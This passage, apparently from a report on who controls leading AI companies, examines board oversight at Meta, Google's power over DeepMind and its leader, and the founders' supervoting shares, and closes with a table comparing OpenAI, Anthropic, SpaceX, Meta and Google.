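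Neither the ruling nor the memo shows whether Meta's directors knew about the pirated books. A chief executive can normally approve a source of training data without asking the board, but their use on this scale exposed Meta to large claims, and employees saw the danger. To oversee such risks, the directors could have required management to tell them whenever the legal department objected to a dataset. Because of Zuckerberg's voting power, though, that rule would have lasted only as long as he tolerated it.

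### Google and the head of its lab

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. Hassabis had co-founded it four years earlier and continued to run it, but he no longer had his own shareholders or board to protect him from Google. For several years DeepMind's leaders negotiated with Google for a more independent legal structure, partly so that one company would not have sole control of very powerful AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google ended those talks in 2021. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both.

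Hassabis's time as head of the lab ended in August 2026. His exit shows how little formal protection the founder of a subsidiary has, but it is poor evidence of a dispute because it doesn't show whether he chose to leave. Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and its parent company, Alphabet, can change the lab's leadership without needing a shareholder vote, a trust or a special class of shares. The lab's staff could still object or leave, but a revolt like OpenAI's is less likely to succeed because they would be leaving one division of a huge company with many other sources of income.

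A parent company can also overrule a lab's founders on policy. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, they reportedly obtained a promise that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Critics, including some employees, saw this as abandoning a commitment. Hassabis co-signed the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. He may have changed his mind, but he had no vote that could have stopped the change if he had objected.

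Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have power over the board because their supervoting shares together carry more than half of the votes, although neither has a majority alone. In 2012 they proposed a class of non-voting shares. More than 85% of the Class A votes cast opposed the proposal, Libbey writes, but the founders' votes carried it. Shareholders sued, and a 2013 settlement added some governance protections before Google issued the shares in 2014.

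The head of Google's AI lab reports to another manager and is therefore easy to remove. But the two people who could overrule everyone else have no executive post, and almost nobody outside the company can hold them to account for how they vote.

| Company | Who can dismiss the person in charge of its AI? | Who could reverse or block that? | Main complaint about unilateral power | Company's or leader's answer |
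|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, or the OpenAI Foundation by replacing that board | No shareholder; staff and investors could make the dismissal unworkable | Former directors said Altman withheld information and resisted oversight | Altman denied intending to deceive the board |
| Anthropic | The board, where the trust chooses four of seven directors | Possibly the founders and employees together, by Mowshowitz's reading | Seven founders control 50.1% of general votes, and the trust's independence is in doubt | The founders are suited to protect the mission from investor pressure |
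| SpaceX | Only holders of a share class that Musk mostly owns | Musk | He sought control of OpenAI in 2017 and personally intervened in Grok's answers | His initial control of OpenAI would have been temporary; Grok should seek the truth |
| Meta | The board | Zuckerberg, by replacing the directors | He refused limits on his voting power, and a memo recorded approval to use pirated books after escalation to him | An independent committee backed the share plan; training on the books was fair use |
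| Google | Pichai, or Alphabet's board through him | Page and Brin, if they vote together | The parent dropped a pledge on weapons and surveillance | Democracies should lead in AI, and companies should support national security |
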